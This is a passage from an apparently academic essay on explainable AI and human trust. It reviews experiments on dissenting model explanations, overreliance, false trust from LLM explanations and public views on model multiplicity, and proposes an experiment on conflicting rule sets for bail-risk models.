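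Reingold and colleagues ran such an experiment with 178 people, who tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. A model with an accuracy of 87% gave its prediction for each of 20 reviews. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw all of this, plus the opposite prediction from a second model, whose accuracy was 79%, and the words that supported that prediction. The fourth group saw the first model's prediction with words for and against it, all from that same model.

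The researchers measured *overreliance*, or how often people agreed with the original model when it was wrong. Overreliance was significantly lower in the group that saw the dissenting model than in the group that saw only supporting words ($p < 0.001$). It was also lower than in the group that saw one model's evidence for and against ($p = 0.009$), so seeing words on both sides doesn't fully explain the effect. People who saw the dissenting model also reported the least trust in the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

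Reingold and colleagues suggest that dissenting explanations may help people calibrate their trust. The evidence for this is weak, because the original model was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews, far more than its usual error rate. Let $a$ be the share of its 12 correct predictions that people followed, and $o$ the share of its 8 wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{12a + 8(1-o)}{20}$$

If overreliance falls by 15 percentage points and accuracy stays exactly the same, people must also follow the model's correct predictions 10 points less often. If they instead followed it 15 points less often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would fall by only 3 points. With about 45 people in each group, a loss that small would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the unchanged accuracy can't show whether people became better at spotting the model's mistakes or just followed it less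 often.

Results from a comparison group suggest that they mostly paid it less attention. The 45 people in this group judged the reviews without help from a model and were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the model's predictions, which they had not seen, was 0.115 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement rose to 0.34 with one supporting explanation, but with the dissenting model it fell back to near the comparison group's level.

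Going back to their own judgment did people no harm on these 20 reviews, because the model was right about only 60% of them. On ordinary hotel reviews, doing so would make people much less accurate, because the model is right 87% of the time and unaided people about 62%.

Whether disagreement between models is a useful warning also depends on how it arises. Reingold and colleagues chose the 20 reviews from the 10% on which their two models disagreed. Disagreement that arises naturally like this is a useful warning, since at least one model must be wrong. But they also show how to produce an opposite prediction on demand, by training a model further on the one review in question with the opposite label. This reversed the prediction for about 80% of test reviews, while the model's overall accuracy stayed at about 88%. If an explanation for the opposite prediction can be produced for nearly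 any review, its existence is weak evidence that the original prediction is wrong.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second explanation from that of the second prediction, because no group saw the opposite prediction without highlighted words. This limits how far its results apply to rival rule sets, since two faithful explanations of one model rarely give different labels. For nearly every defendant, a judge would see two sets of reasons for the same label, which might reassure the judge instead of causing worry.

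The group that saw evidence for and against from a single model is closer to that situation, and its benefit was smaller. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found a more encouraging result for answers from language models. Explanations that argued only for an answer persuaded people to accept many wrong answers and produced much more false trust than the other conditions, while explanations that gave points for and against produced the least. Written objections may be easier to check than highlighted words. The reduction in false trust is better evidence of well-placed trust than a fall in overreliance alone, because false trust counts only the answers that people accept. But the objections concern whether an answer is correct, whereas conflicting bail rules concern which features a model uses.

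### What people want when models conflict

Learning that another model gives different answers doesn't necessarily make people reject a model. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, described a model to members of the public and asked how fair it was. They then explained that another, equally good model would give some people a different answer, and asked again. The scenarios covered eight tasks with different stakes. After learning about the second model, participants were more likely to say that the outcomes might be unfair than that using the model was inappropriate.

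Participants had stronger views about what should happen when two models disagreed about a person. They most wanted a human expert to decide. They strongly opposed the usual practice of ignoring the conflict and using the original model. They liked a random choice least, although some philosophers recommend it as the fairest solution.

Meyer and colleagues asked about disagreement between models, and the preferred remedy, having an expert decide, works less well when the disagreement is between explanations of one model. An expert can decide whether a defendant should go free when two models disagree, but can't tell whether a model uses race just by reading two conflicting sets of rules that explain it.

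### The missing experiment

No large study seems to have shown people two conflicting, faithful rule sets for the same model. The closest is the follow-up to the bail study, in which six students could explore several explanations. So we don't know whether such a conflict would make people distrust the model, pick the rules they like better, or ask for more evidence.

The rule sets also limit how well readers can place their trust. Suppose one court's model uses race and another's uses only proxies for race. Both courts receive the same two rule sets, one that mentions race and one that doesn't, and each set matches both models equally well. Readers in both courts see the same thing, so on average they will trust the two models equally, even though the models differ in the way that matters to them. Any loss of trust caused by the conflict between the rule sets will also be the same on average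 for both models.

Showing both sets of rules could still warn readers who might otherwise see only the rules without race and be too confident that the model ignores it. A display could also report the range of reliance on race across all the faithful explanations, but that range would also be the same in both courts. For their trust to depend on the model, readers need to see something that differs between the courts, such as the result of changing each defendant's race and running the model again.

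An experiment could give all participants both rule sets, but only half of them the test result. If the result raised trust in the model that ignores race and lowered trust in the other, people would be using the evidence well. They might not, since the eight judges in the pretrial risk study ignored such one-feature changes.
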